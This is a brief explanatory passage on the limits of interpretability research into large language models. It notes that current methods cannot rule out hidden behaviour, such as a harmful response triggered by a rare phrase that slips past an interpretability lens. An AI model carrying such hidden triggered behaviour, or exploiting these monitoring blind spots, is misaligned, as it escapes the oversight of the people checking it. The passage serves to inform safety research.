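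Nobody can yet fully describe how a large language model works, or work out from its weights how it will respond to every new kind of request. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic said of its own models that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The shared representations that its researchers described in 2026 can also be read, but most of a model's activity lies outside them.

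These methods also cannot yet rule out hidden behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the lens. A harmful response that training had made automatic might bypass it, as the ability to continue a Spanish passage does. Researchers who know the rare phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour can try to trace its effects, but they have no method for showing that no such phrase exists.
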